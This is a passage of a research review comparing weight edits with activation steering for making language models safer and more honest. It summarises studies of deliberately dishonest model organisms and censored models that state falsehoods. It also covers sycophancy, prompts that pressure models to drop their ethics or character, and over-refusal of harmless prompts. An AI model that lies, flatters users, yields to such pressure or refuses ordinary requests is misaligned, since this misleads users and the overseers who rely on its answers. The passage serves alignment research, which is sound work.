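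The safety tests used harmful requests disguised by two automated attacks. Steer2Edit raised the refusal rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 49.9% to 88.2%, while its average score on three tests of ability fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. The truthfulness tests measured how often a model gave the true answer a higher probability than a false one, which is closer to accuracy than to honesty. On TruthfulQA, Steer2Edit raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 40.3% to 53.1%, while its ability score fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. When ability scores were matched, Steer2Edit beat the strongest steering method by an average of 17.2% in safety and 9.8% in truthfulness.

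The truthfulness result did not depend much on which model labelled the examples. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the original labelling model, TruthfulQA accuracy was 50.6% and ability didn't fall. The safety gains had larger side effects. After editing, Llama-2-70B-Chat reached 97.0% refusal, compared with 79.4% for the best steering setting, but its ability score dropped from 51.8% to 35.7%. The edited 7B model also refused 66.4% of harmless prompts that looked risky, up from 60.1%. Steering at a strength that caused about as many needless refusals reached only 60.5% safety.

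Sun, Yan and colleagues ran an ablation that bears on whether the two operations are the same. They replaced k with the component's average input, which makes the edit act on nearly every text, much as a vector does. Llama-3-8B remained almost as truthful (50.4%), but its ability score fell from 62.7% to 25.3%. Llama-2-7B remained just as safe, but its ability score fell from 28.0% to 21.8%. On Gemma-2-2B the change made hardly any difference. Making the edit depend on the input therefore added little to the trait, but in most of these models it protected other abilities.

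This does not show that weight edits are better in general. AUSteer, which strengthens selected activations while the model runs, reached 77.2% safety on Llama-2-7B and scored slightly higher than Steer2Edit on ability (30.2% against 28.0%). Careful selection of components therefore explains some of Steer2Edit's advantage over ordinary vectors, and Sun, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not separate this from the effect of editing weights. They also trained rank-one LoRAs on the positive examples used to build the vectors, but the LoRAs barely changed the models.

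### Many layers and many inputs

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare small changes to an MLP's weights with small changes to activations. To a first approximation, steering before the MLP can imitate changes to every matrix except the last, and steering after the MLP can also account for changes to the last. They show that the similarity has limits, even when steering applies a trained matrix to the activation instead of adding a constant.

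Their argument concerns the residual stream. A layer outputs x + W₂F(x), where x is the activation it receives and F(x) is the MLP's internal result. Changing W₂ affects only the second term, while multiplying the layer's output by a matrix affects both. As a one-dimensional example, suppose W₂ is 1 and F sets negative numbers to zero. Inputs of 1 and −1 then give outputs of 2 and −1. If the desired outputs are 3 and −2, changing W₂ can turn the 2 into 3 but can't affect the −1. Multiplying the original outputs by 1.5 gives 3 and −1.5, and adding 1 to them gives 3 and 0. Changing W₂ and rescaling the output together can produce both desired values.

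*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) includes a theorem that a form of additive steering can always be rewritten as a restricted LoRA-style change to later weights. This seems to contradict the argument of Adila and colleagues, but the proof treats the network as linear and leaves out the residual connection, which their argument depends on.

In practice, adding to activations instead of changing weights can lower scores only modestly. Across four models and six question-answering and reasoning tasks, Adila and colleagues found that training one added vector per layer scored on average 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. Rank-8 adapters, which make the addition depend on the activation, came within 0.9 points. Some individual gaps were larger. On ListOps, which asks for the result of long nested operations on lists, Qwen 3 4B scored 11.8 points lower with the vectors than with full fine-tuning.

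How closely a vector can match a weight edit also depends on where the edit is made. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* examines a simplified form of attention, in which rank-one edits to the matrices that write into the residual stream always shift it along a single direction, as a vector would. The direction of the shift varies with the context when the rank-one edits are made to the query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights between tokens. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses this by placing low-rank adapters on all the attention matrices, so that a fixed edit changes attention differently for each pair of tokens.

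Some evidence for the unified view comes from models that generate images and video. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) fitted steering vectors and a LoRA with the same number of parameters to such models, and detected no advantage for the LoRA. The vectors' direction mattered, because the fitted ones raised an image-quality score by 1.4 points, while random ones of the same length lowered it by 4.7. But matching the parameter count limited the LoRA to rank 1 or 2, so a larger one might do better. The result also doesn't show whether, in moral training, a vector that matches a weight edit on familiar dilemmas would still match it on new ones.

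## Does the change hold in unfamiliar situations?

Supporters of weight edits argue that these edits work better than added vectors on texts unlike the examples both were built from, and most direct comparisons support this. Such a difference would suggest that changing weights and adding to activations are not the same operation. But the weight edits in these comparisons usually received far more training than the vectors, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference.

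### What counts as unfamiliar

The examples behind an honesty intervention are usually a few hundred answers to short questions, half from an honest system prompt and half from a dishonest one. A situation is off-distribution when it is unlike those examples. This can happen in at least four ways:

- The topic changes, for example from geography to politics.
- The answer format changes, for example from written answers to a choice between A and B.
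- Someone puts pressure on the model. A user may insist on a wrong answer, or an instruction may assign a role that conflicts with the trait.
- Someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose after the builder has finished the intervention.

New questions from the same source are a much easier test than questions on a new topic or in a new format. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and used one set of multiple-choice questions to choose layers and coefficients. Across 109 settings, the vectors moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on those questions and 12.4 points on fresh ones from the same datasets, which had the same topics and format.

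### Contrastive weight steering against persona vectors

The most direct comparison is in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. The MATS researchers built contrastive weight edits and persona vectors from a deliberately narrow set of examples, because they thought people may one day be able to judge an AI's behaviour only in situations much simpler than the ones it works in. They then ran four experiments.

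The first test was on sycophancy, and its questions differed more from the original examples than those in earlier work on activation steering. The persona vectors were surprisingly weak. Weight steering did better, especially at changing an answer's content as well as its tone. Suppose a user says that 7 × 8 is 54 and asks the model to confirm it. Changing only the tone might remove the praise from the reply but leave the agreement, so the model would be no more honest. Changing the content would make it answer 56.

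The second experiment used a toy task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The researchers fine-tuned a model on questions in which the user also suggests an answer, and the suggestion is always right, such as 12 for 24 and 36. The model can learn either to calculate the answer or to repeat the user's, since both fit the training examples equally well. In the test the user is always wrong, suggesting 6, for instance, so a model that repeats the user fails. The researchers tried to undo the effects of this fine-tuning by steering, and weight steering again worked better. The task combines two of the changes listed above, later fine-tuning and a misleading user.

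For the third experiment, the researchers steered models toward "evil" and gave them multiple-choice questions with an ethical and an unethical option. When the models answered directly, weight steering carried over to this new format better than activation steering did. When the models reasoned in writing first, the results depended surprisingly heavily on the exact format of the question, so the ranking of the methods is less certain. Activation steering also caused more mismatches between the written reasoning and the final answer. Such mismatches would be a serious fault in an honesty intervention, because they would mislead anyone who reads the reasoning to check the answer.

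In the last experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model never to refuse questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then tried to make it refuse harmful requests phrased in the same style. They built the interventions from only a narrow set of extremely harmful questions. The weight edit worked, but activation steering built from the same refusal data did not. Steering away from "evil" was also less effective with activations than with weights. However, mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data generalized surprisingly far, so a developer who still controls the fine-tuning may need neither method.

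Activation addition sometimes works even after later fine-tuning. In the April 2026 experiments, mirror projection restored honesty in a model that had since been fine-tuned on risky financial data, though that was a different trait in a different model.

The MATS researchers list several limits of their study. The tasks were simple and controlled, and the checks for side effects were narrow multiple-choice tests. Persona vectors were the only activation method they tested, though they also tried steering at every layer. They did not test preventative steering, which adds a vector during fine-tuning to keep the model from learning the unwanted trait. Earlier work had sometimes found this more effective than steering after fine-tuning. They would like to see harder tests, such as whether an edit built only from chat data can prevent blatant misbehaviour when a model works as an agent on code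 or mathematics.

The single activation baseline is the most important of these limits, because persona vectors are differences of means, a weak form of activation steering. Heyman and Vandeputte compared several methods on the persona-vector data, each at a strength that kept coherence at 80. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference of means scored 49.8 for the trait, a fixed vector trained to imitate the effect of a prompt scored 87.9, and their version with a different strength for each token scored 99.1. On Qwen2.5-7B, the trained fixed vector (73.5) was no improvement on the difference of means (74.8). These scores come from familiar questions, so they do not show that trained vectors would also have held up in the four MATS experiments, but they do show that a method can beat a persona vector without beating other forms of activation addition.

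### New topics and free text

Raj also tested difference-of-means vectors for sycophancy on new topics. Some vectors came from questions about research on language processing and others from questions about politics, and Raj tried each on the other topic. There were 16 tests, covering four models, two topics, and a positive and a negative coefficient. The answers moved the intended way in 14 of them, and in nine the change was larger than chance could easily explain. In the nine cases where a vector had clearly worked on its own topic, the median share of its effect that remained on the new topic was 46.5%.

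Steering probably weakens on new topics partly because a vector picks up the topic of its examples along with the trait. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested this in a toy experiment by planting an irrelevant topic in the examples. The effect of ordinary steering fell by 46%, while the effect of the paper's own method fell by 12%. That method keeps only the directions along which the trait varies and suppresses those that other classes of text share. It also kept the trait and the fluency of the text steady over multi-turn conversations, while other steering methods drifted. So part of the weakness on new topics comes from how builders usually make vectors, and they can fix it without changing the weights.

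Changing the format caused more problems. Raj kept the layers and coefficients chosen on multiple-choice questions and had the models write full answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the answers from 0 to 4 without being told which came from a steered model. The table shows the averages over the four models.

| Behaviour | Negative coefficient | No steering | Positive coefficient |
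|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed in the intended direction with both positive and negative coefficients. The models refused less with a negative coefficient but no more with a positive one, and they made things up slightly more often whichever coefficient Raj used. In 12 of 288 cases, Llama 3.1 produced an answer that never ended, which a multiple-choice test could not have revealed. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings, and 24 prompts is a small sample. The sycophancy result looks more favorable to activation addition than the MATS result does, but a single score does not separate content from tone.

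The hallucination vectors did much better on TruthfulQA, where the model again chose between two answers. Results shifted in the intended direction in seven of eight tests, each by more than chance would explain. Since the format was familiar even though the questions were new, this suggests that format mattered more than subject for this behaviour.

### Why a steering vector can push the wrong way

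Steering vectors can fail even on familiar questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested difference-of-means vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about a model's personality, attitudes and potentially dangerous behaviour. For each question, they compared the scores of the two answers with and without steering. The vectors worked on average, but they made the wanted answer less likely for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. This counts even tiny shifts, so it does not mean that a third of the answers flipped.

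Changing the prompts hardly helped. The researchers built vectors with seven kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. No kind was clearly best, although the vectors often pointed in quite different directions (cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86). A lack of data didn't seem to be the problem either, since repeated samples of 200 or more examples gave almost identical vectors.

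Steering was more likely to succeed when the activation differences from the contrast pairs pointed in similar directions. Suppose the differences from three pairs are (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1) and (0.9, 0). Their average, about (0.97, 0), points nearly the same way as each of them. If the differences are instead (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.4, −0.1), the average is (0.2, 0.3), which points partly away from the third. Adding this vector helps on average, but it pushes the activations for texts like those in the third pair in the wrong direction.

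The second predictor was how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average projections of the positive and negative examples, and σ₊ and σ₋ measure how widely each group is spread, the separation is:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √( ½(σ₊² + σ₋²) )

If the two groups average 1 and −1, a spread of 0.5 in each gives a d′ of 4 and very little overlap, while a spread of 2 gives a d′ of 1 and heavy overlap. This may explain why Bas and Novak, who looked only at the distance between positive and negative examples, found that it did not predict success. Even when the distance is large, the groups can overlap if the examples are widely scattered. Bas and Novak also scored written answers, whereas Braun and colleagues used multiple choice.

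Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer thesis on the same question, that a constant shift is too simple for many behaviours because the model does not represent them along a single straight line. For such behaviours, the vector is a compromise between the examples in the dataset, so it may work poorly on unfamiliar text that resembles the examples it steered poorly.

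A weight edit could in principle avoid this, because it can push different texts in different directions. Braun and colleagues did not test weight edits, and they are unsure whether their findings extend to methods that multiply the activation by a matrix. So the explanation is consistent with the MATS results but does not confirm them.

### Telling the model to drop its character

Pressure is the unfamiliar situation that matters most for honesty, because a model usually has a reason to lie only when someone or something gives it one. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of pressure by giving models one of 11 characters and then telling them to stop playing it. The characters included a sarcastic one, a candid one that puts humanity's interests first, and a malicious one that hides harm in helpful-sounding advice.

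Their weight edit took several steps to make:

1. Write about ten statements in the first person that describe the character.
2. Have a larger model answer prompts in character while the model to be trained answers them normally. Train a LoRA of rank 64 to prefer the first kind of answer.
3. Have the trained model write about its own values and hold conversations with a copy of itself.
4. Train a second LoRA on these texts and merge the two.

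For comparison, the researchers gave the original model the character description as a system prompt, or steered its activations with a vector built from answers written in character. All the models then responded to 500 prompts, each followed by an instruction such as to answer naturally and not role-play. The researchers used eight such instructions. A classifier predicted the character from each response, so a high score meant that the model had stayed in character despite the instruction.

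Models given system prompts often went back to sounding like ordinary assistants. Activation steering was much more robust on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but poor on Qwen 2.5 7B. The trained characters held up best on average. Both interventions beat system prompts, probably because a new instruction can contradict an earlier one but cannot switch off a vector or undo a weight edit.

The steered responses were also less coherent. A language model that compared pairs of responses preferred the trained model's in 78% of cases on Llama, 94% on Qwen and 82% on Gemma. Stronger steering would probably keep a character in place more reliably but make the text less coherent, so robustness can be compared fairly only at equal coherence.

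The researchers also put unequal effort into the two methods. Character training used about 14 million tokens of text for each character and model. The vector was the first principal component of differences between responses, and the researchers set its strength by hand, at 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. They reasonably regard the need for this tuning as a drawback of steering, but a badly chosen strength on Qwen could also explain the one clear failure.

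In another test in the study, the original model gave a first answer in its usual manner, and the trained model then had to continue the conversation. After training step 2 alone, the classifier's score was 0.79 on Llama, 0.66 on Qwen and 0.84 on Gemma, where 1 is perfect. After all four steps, it was 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. Both versions are weight edits, so much of the robustness comes from the training data rather than the choice to edit weights.

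### Moral training under pressure

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) comes closest to linking a weight edit to a vector under pressure. Singh trained LoRAs by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards. The models played a repeated game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other in every round. The reward combined the payoff from the game with another model's rating of the moral reasoning behind each move.

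Unlike the game, the test consisted of short stories about matters such as bribery, whistleblowing and the sharing of scarce resources, each with four possible actions. Singh had scored every action from 0 to 1 for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness. A model's score is the average, so lower is better. The models answered both without pressure and under five kinds of instruction that urged them to set ethics aside. Some appealed to practicality or expert authority, and one assigned the role of an unscrupulous fictional character.

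In a first experiment with 30 stories, training included none of these pressures. The pressures raised the untrained Gemma-2-27B's score by an average of 0.162, but the trained model's by only 0.031, so the training carried over to a new task and new pressures. The training worked less well on smaller models. On Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the effect of four of the pressures but not that of the fictional role, and the differences on Llama-3.1-8B were too small to distinguish from chance.

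Singh then trained Gemma-2-27B again with pressure in a quarter of the games and tested it on 205 stories. To check that the moral part of the reward mattered, Singh also trained models with random rewards and the same pressures. These models were no more robust than the untrained model.

Singh then tested whether adding a vector to the activations could have the same effect as training. The vector was the trained model's average activation at layer 21 minus the untrained model's average on the same prompts. Singh added it to the untrained model at every token. The scores are in the table.

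| Situation | Untrained | Untrained with vector | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.045 |
| Fictional role | 0.280 | 0.198 | 0.167 |
| Average of the other four pressures | 0.224 | 0.092 | 0.052 |

Averaged over all five, pressure raised the untrained model's score by 0.173 in this experiment. The rise was 0.054 with the vector and 0.030 with training, so the vector recovered 83% of what training achieved:

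(0.173 − 0.054) / (0.173 − 0.030) = 0.83

The vector also lowered accuracy less on a separate test of moral judgment, from 78% to 74.5%, while the trained model scored about 68%.

The fictional role was the main exception, and it was difficult for both methods. Training lowered the untrained model's score by only 40% there, and the vector lowered it by 29%, from 0.280 to 0.198. Singh writes that the vector recovers only 29% for the fictional role, but this figure is not comparable to the overall 83%, which is the share of training's benefit that the vector recovered. Measured that way, the vector did about as well for the fictional role as for the other pressures.

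The training data may explain this. The games with pressure included only unnamed fictional roles, and the trained model resisted those almost completely (0.048). Singh kept named characters out of training, and they remained much more effective. Singh also switched off 160 attention heads in the trained model, one at a time, and found 25 that seemed to protect its ethics and 38 that seemed to help the fictional role. A single vector cannot strengthen one group while weakening the other, which might explain what the vector missed, but the test used only 30 stories.

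These results suggest that a vector can reproduce much of what a weight edit has learned, but not that someone could have found the vector without the weight edit. When Singh instead contrasted prompts with and without pressure inside the trained model, which is closer to the usual method, the resulting direction had no effect. Unlike the trained model, the vector was also not really tested in unfamiliar situations, because it seems to come from the same 1,025 prompts with pressure that Singh then used to test it, and Singh chose the strength that worked best on them. Half that strength at layers 18 or 24 did not help, and four times the strength left most answers unreadable.

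### A comparison of equal effort

A fair test would give both methods the same model, contrast pairs and training objective. One arm would train a LoRA, and another would train one added vector per layer. A third would use the difference of means, to show how much the training contributes. Training only the biases would also be a useful check because it changes stored parameters but still adds only a constant. The MATS researchers have tried a version of bias-only training.

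The researchers would try the same number of settings for each arm, using only familiar questions. They would then set the strengths so that every arm did equally well on a test of general ability, much as Sun, Yan and colleagues did when they compared Steer2Edit with steering. Next, they would freeze everything, as Raj did, and test all the arms on new topics, in free text, under pressure, and after further fine-tuning. They would report both the average effect and how many individual answers moved the wrong way.

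If the trained vectors held up as well as the LoRA, the advantage in the MATS experiments would have come from training rather than from editing the weights. If the LoRA did better, the most likely reason would be that it can respond differently to different inputs. Adding a vector whose strength varies by token would then show how well activation addition can do the same. For honesty, the test under pressure should also check what the model believes, as MASK does.

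## Which interventions make models more honest

Two studies have tried both fine-tuning and activation addition on the same dishonest models. Fine-tuning was among the best methods in both, and activation addition was not. More recent work got much larger gains from steering vectors, but it used different models and did not compare the vectors with a weight edit. The results are hard to combine because the studies use different kinds of dishonest model and score honest answers differently.

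### LoRRA on the MASK test

Ren and colleagues used MASK to test two ways of making a model more honest. The first added a line before the existing system prompt, asking the model to respond honestly and truthfully. The second, LoRRA, trains a LoRA to reproduce the effect of such an instruction. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the honesty score.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
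|---|---|---|
| Honesty instruction | +12.2 | +8.8 |
| LoRRA | +6.6 | +13.1 |

The LoRRA result is evidence for a weight edit, because the finished model runs with changed weights and no added vector. A reader could easily take it as support for activation addition, because the paper calls LoRRA representation engineering, a term that also covers honesty vectors.

The instruction did 5.6 points better than LoRRA on the smaller model and 4.3 points worse on the larger one. With 1,500 examples, the sampling error on such a difference is about two points, and a second training run might have changed LoRRA's score further. The experiment therefore supports the claim that LoRRA reduces lying, but not that it works better than asking the model to be honest.

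The models' small size is another reason for caution. Ren and colleagues found that larger models more often gave consistent answers to the belief questions. Small models like these more often lack a stable belief, so part of LoRRA's gain could come from making their beliefs even less stable.

### Anthropic's dishonest models

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published a broader comparison, *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*. It covered 32 model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a fault so that they can study it), according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of that month's papers.

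The main result, from *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary on a teaching site, is that fine-tuning on general honesty data raised the honesty rate from 27% to 65% across five settings. The Anthropic researchers also tried training only on self-reports, in which a model that has just deceived someone admits it when asked, and this raised the rate to 52%. In three of the five settings, earlier training had taught the models to tell lies unrelated to the self-report data, and training on that data made them tell those lies less often.

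Honesty training seems to work only if it includes situations in which the model would otherwise have lied. A model that already says Paris is the capital of France has nothing to correct when it trains on that answer. In related work, training a model to give honest self-reports had almost no effect elsewhere when the model was already giving them. The honest fine-tune in contrastive weight steering is trained on answers to simple questions, so it may also learn little about honesty. Most of the useful difference between the honest and dishonest fine-tunes would then come from the dishonest one.

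In Anthropic's study, activation steering reduced dishonesty much less than fine-tuning did. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a post by the researchers behind the April 2026 experiments, reports a relative reduction of about 15%. Fine-tuning reduced the share of dishonest answers from 73% to 35%, a relative reduction of 52%.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) don't accept that this shows a limit of steering. In their experiments, described in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steering cut lying on MASK by about 60%. They attribute much of the difference in results to the examples used to build the vector and the choice of layer.

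The best evidence for the new honesty vector comes from AuditBench. With AuditBench's own honesty-steering tool, the investigating agent uncovered hidden behaviours in 35 to 39% of cases, slightly fewer than with no steering, whereas the new vector roughly doubled the unsteered rate. Two honesty vectors can thus give very different results on the same models, so a poor result from one is weak evidence about how well steering can work. But the new tool also steers only selected tokens, so the comparison does not show whether the improvement came from the examples, the layer or the token selection.

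The 60% from steering and the 52% from fine-tuning can't be compared directly because they come from different models and tests. Three of Anthropic's settings involved models trained to lie, while MASK tests an ordinary model under pressure. A fair comparison would require testing the new vector on Anthropic's models, or Anthropic's fine-tuning on Llama-3.3-70B.

### Censorship as a natural test

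Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models that were dishonest without researchers having trained them to be. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive topics, including how China treats its Uyghur minority, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and the protests in Tiananmen Square in 1989. When asked about these topics, the models often refuse to answer, change the subject or state falsehoods. They occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge.

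A censored model is a better test than a model trained to lie for an experiment. Artificial training may confine the lying to a narrow part of the model, where a method can find it for reasons unrelated to honesty. It may also be unlike whatever produces falsehoods in models that people actually use. But censorship is only one kind of dishonesty, and it depends on the subject of the question, whereas MASK gives the model a reason to lie about almost anything.

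Casademunt and colleagues generated 960 questions on 12 censored subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten to tune their methods and the other 90 to test them. An uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, answered each question 20 times, and these answers supplied more than 1,500 facts, which a third model checked. Each method produced ten answers to every question. Another model scored each answer's honesty based on accuracy and completeness, and noted which facts the answer mentioned or contradicted.

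They compared these methods on Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

- a system prompt that asks for honesty or neutrality
- writing the first words of the reply, so that the model continues from them
- asking the model to continue a plain document instead of a chat, with an "Unbiased AI" as the next speaker
- showing it 16 questions that it has already answered truthfully
- removing the direction for refusal from the weights
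- fine-tuning on general honesty data
- adding an honesty vector to the activations

The plain document, the 16 examples and honesty fine-tuning were the most reliable. Fine-tuning did best on the 8B model, where the share of facts recovered rose from 26% to 73%. That figure pools ten answers, and a fact counts if the model states it correctly more often than it contradicts it. A fact stated correctly in only one answer and never contradicted still counts, so a single answer would contain fewer facts than 73% suggests.

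The fine-tuning data contained honest replies to system prompts that encourage deception, and honest confessions after a deceptive turn. None of it was about the censored subjects, so the recovered facts must have come from the model's own knowledge. Western models wrote some versions of the data, but versions written by the censored models themselves generally worked better, so the models probably did not simply copy a Western model's views.

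Casademunt and colleagues tried two steering vectors. The first followed Anthropic's study and used a single contrast pair, in which a model told to deceive either admits or denies its intent. The second was the difference of means over 306 pairs, in which the same statement follows an instruction to be accurate or inaccurate. The two vectors performed about equally, and steering was not among the most reliable methods.

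This result weakens one part of the reply from Herbster and colleagues, since using hundreds of pairs instead of one did not help. But Herbster and colleagues argue for better examples as well as more of them, and their vector came from the model's own honest and dishonest answers to 50 scenarios. Casademunt and colleagues also tried only two depths, halfway and three-quarters of the way through the model. Halfway was the best depth in Qwen3.6-27B, which is more closely related to the censored models, but not in Llama-3.3-70B.

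Adding a direction derived from the same 306 pairs was not one of the better ways to make the model tell the truth, but the pairs were more useful for detecting falsehoods. A classifier trained on their activations could recognise false answers on censored subjects, and on the 8B model it did nearly as well as asking the model to judge the answer. These results fit Clark's objection that a direction can separate honest from dishonest text without controlling what the model writes.

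### Whether the gain comes from honesty

Honesty fine-tuning may work partly for reasons other than the honest content of its data. Training on Alpaca, the general set of instructions and responses that LoRRA also uses, made the censored models more truthful too. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that any further training may weaken the censorship, or that ordinary instruction data may itself promote honesty. Honesty data still did better than Alpaca, so its content probably contributed something. Honesty fell when they replaced Alpaca's answers with ones written by DeepSeek, so further training does not always help.

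A similar doubt applies to the 16 examples. Giving the models example answers to random chat requests, unrelated to truthfulness, produced much of the same improvement, so a long conversation may just make the models less likely to follow their censorship training.

*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes a stricter control. The researchers fine-tuned models on short pieces of reasoning that ended in a true or a false answer, such as whether an author was a man or a woman. In one version, the false answer contradicted the reasoning just before it. They tested the models on the censorship questions, MASK and several other tests. On the censorship questions, the training changed the models in the same way whether the answers in the training data were true or false.

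Without the models trained on false answers, the researchers might have mistaken this change for an effect of honesty training. Contrastive weight steering includes such a control because it subtracts a dishonest fine-tune. LoRRA and Anthropic's honesty fine-tuning do not subtract one, and adding a dishonest fine-tune as a control would show how much of their improvement depends on honesty.

The details of the training data also matter. Self-report fine-tuning trains a model on short dialogues in which it gives a wrong answer and then admits the mistake. This has made models more honest on quite different tasks, including admitting hidden objectives. *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on-policy* compares using wrong answers from an outside source with using the model's own. Training on the model's own wrong answers removed an unwanted side effect but was less effective,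 and the researchers could not establish why.

### Fine-tuning on wrong answers, then adding the difference

If changing a model's weights amounts to adding something to its activations, it should be possible to fine-tune a model to answer wrongly, measure how its activations differ from an honest model's, and add that difference to the honest model's activations to make it answer wrongly too. Zolfaghari (2026) tested this in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, using five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. Each model had one LoRA trained on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and another trained on plausible wrong answers.

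A simple classifier could tell activations from the two versions apart almost perfectly, usually within the first three layers. Zolfaghari took the difference between the two versions' average activations and added it to the honest version at the layer where the classifier worked best. A coefficient of 1 made the added vector as long as the average activation at that layer, and positive coefficients push toward the dishonest version. The table shows the share of incorrect answers on 60 questions.

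| Model | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 78% | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 50% | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-2B (average of three runs) | 59% | 46% | 47% | 48% | 63% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 50% | 55% | 50% | 48% | 55% |

A strong push, whether positive or negative, usually increased errors. If the direction controlled dishonesty, they would instead rise steadily from left to right. Most of the changes are also small compared with the standard error of about 6.5 points for one model. Zolfaghari read five sample answers for each setting and often found single words or short strings repeated dozens of times once the coefficient reached 1, positive or negative. The scoring measured each answer's similarity to correct and incorrect reference answers, so scores for nonsense answers mean little.

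Zolfaghari draws no conclusion about whether the direction causes wrong answers, and the experiment's setup made this hard to test. The vector was very long, and in all but one of the models it was added at one of the first three layers, where strong steering had also produced nonsense in Qwen3.5-27B. Singh's vector, which also came from a trained model, worked at layer 21 with a strength chosen by testing. Even without steering, the honest versions' answers were scored as incorrect 43 to 53% of the time, so either the honest training had done little or the scoring was very noisy.

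Two other findings are relevant to any direction taken from fine-tuned models. First, the direction depended heavily on wording. When Zolfaghari rephrased the questions, the direction's ability to separate honest from dishonest activations fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Second, in a control, a classifier could also distinguish nearly perfectly between two LoRAs trained on random data unrelated to honesty, so being able to tell two fine-tunes apart doesn't show that they differ in honesty. The direction that separated the random LoRAs was almost perpendicular to the dishonesty direction, which suggests that the dishonesty direction was not just a by-product of training, though removing the random-LoRA direction did make the classifier less confident.

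### Liars that may believe what they say

Zolfaghari does not claim that the dishonest versions knew the right answers. A model trained on wrong answers may have learned to believe them, in which case it is inaccurate but honest. Many studies of models trained to lie have the same problem. *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Cooney, Africa and Irving, found that many existing models of this kind do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say.

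A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may still believe it is blue, may have come to believe it is green, or may produce the sentence as a reflex, as a post about *Did you lie?* explains. The researchers surveyed seven families of trained models and found only limited evidence that most of them believed something different from what they said. The people who built the models had usually checked only that the behaviour appeared, without checking for a different belief. The researchers therefore built 13 reasoning models and checked their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning.

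If a trained liar had lost its earlier belief, the honest answers Anthropic got after fine-tuning would mean that the new training had undone the old, not that the model had started to say what it believed. There is some evidence that the belief survived. According to the summary of Anthropic's study, models trained to lie could still pick out their own lies when asked separately, scoring 0.82 to 0.88 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Smith and Chughtai (2025) caution that follow-up questions such as "did you just lie?" share many of the problems of methods that examine activations.

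The evidence from the censored models is stronger. When asked to judge their own false answers as if another model had written them, they did nearly as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini. Asking them to confess was less reliable, and the 8B model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. MASK doesn't use models trained to lie, and it asks each model what it believes. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure to lie and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its replies matched MASK's label in 83.6% of cases.

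### Evasion, length and accuracy

An intervention that makes a model say less would score well on MASK but poorly on the censorship test, where an answer loses credit for the facts it leaves out. The censorship test favors interventions that make the model say more. The plain-document method, for instance, produced much longer text than the other ways of starting a reply, which helps to explain how many facts it recovered.

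The censorship score also measures accuracy, because it compares an answer with facts from another model rather than with the censored model's own beliefs. A model that never learned a fact loses credit for leaving it out. This matters more when comparing different models than when comparing two interventions on the same model, because neither intervention can supply knowledge the model lacks. Casademunt and colleagues could not tell whether the 8B model scored lower than the 32B model because of stronger censorship or weaker general ability. The effects of system prompts and honesty fine-tuning also differed a lot between the two, although both are Qwen3 models.

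Casademunt and colleagues did not compare changing weights with adding to activations on the largest models, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. These models were so large that the researchers did not try fine-tuning or steering on them. All three scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty at first, and the plain document and the 16 examples improved them considerably.

### Valuing honesty and being honest

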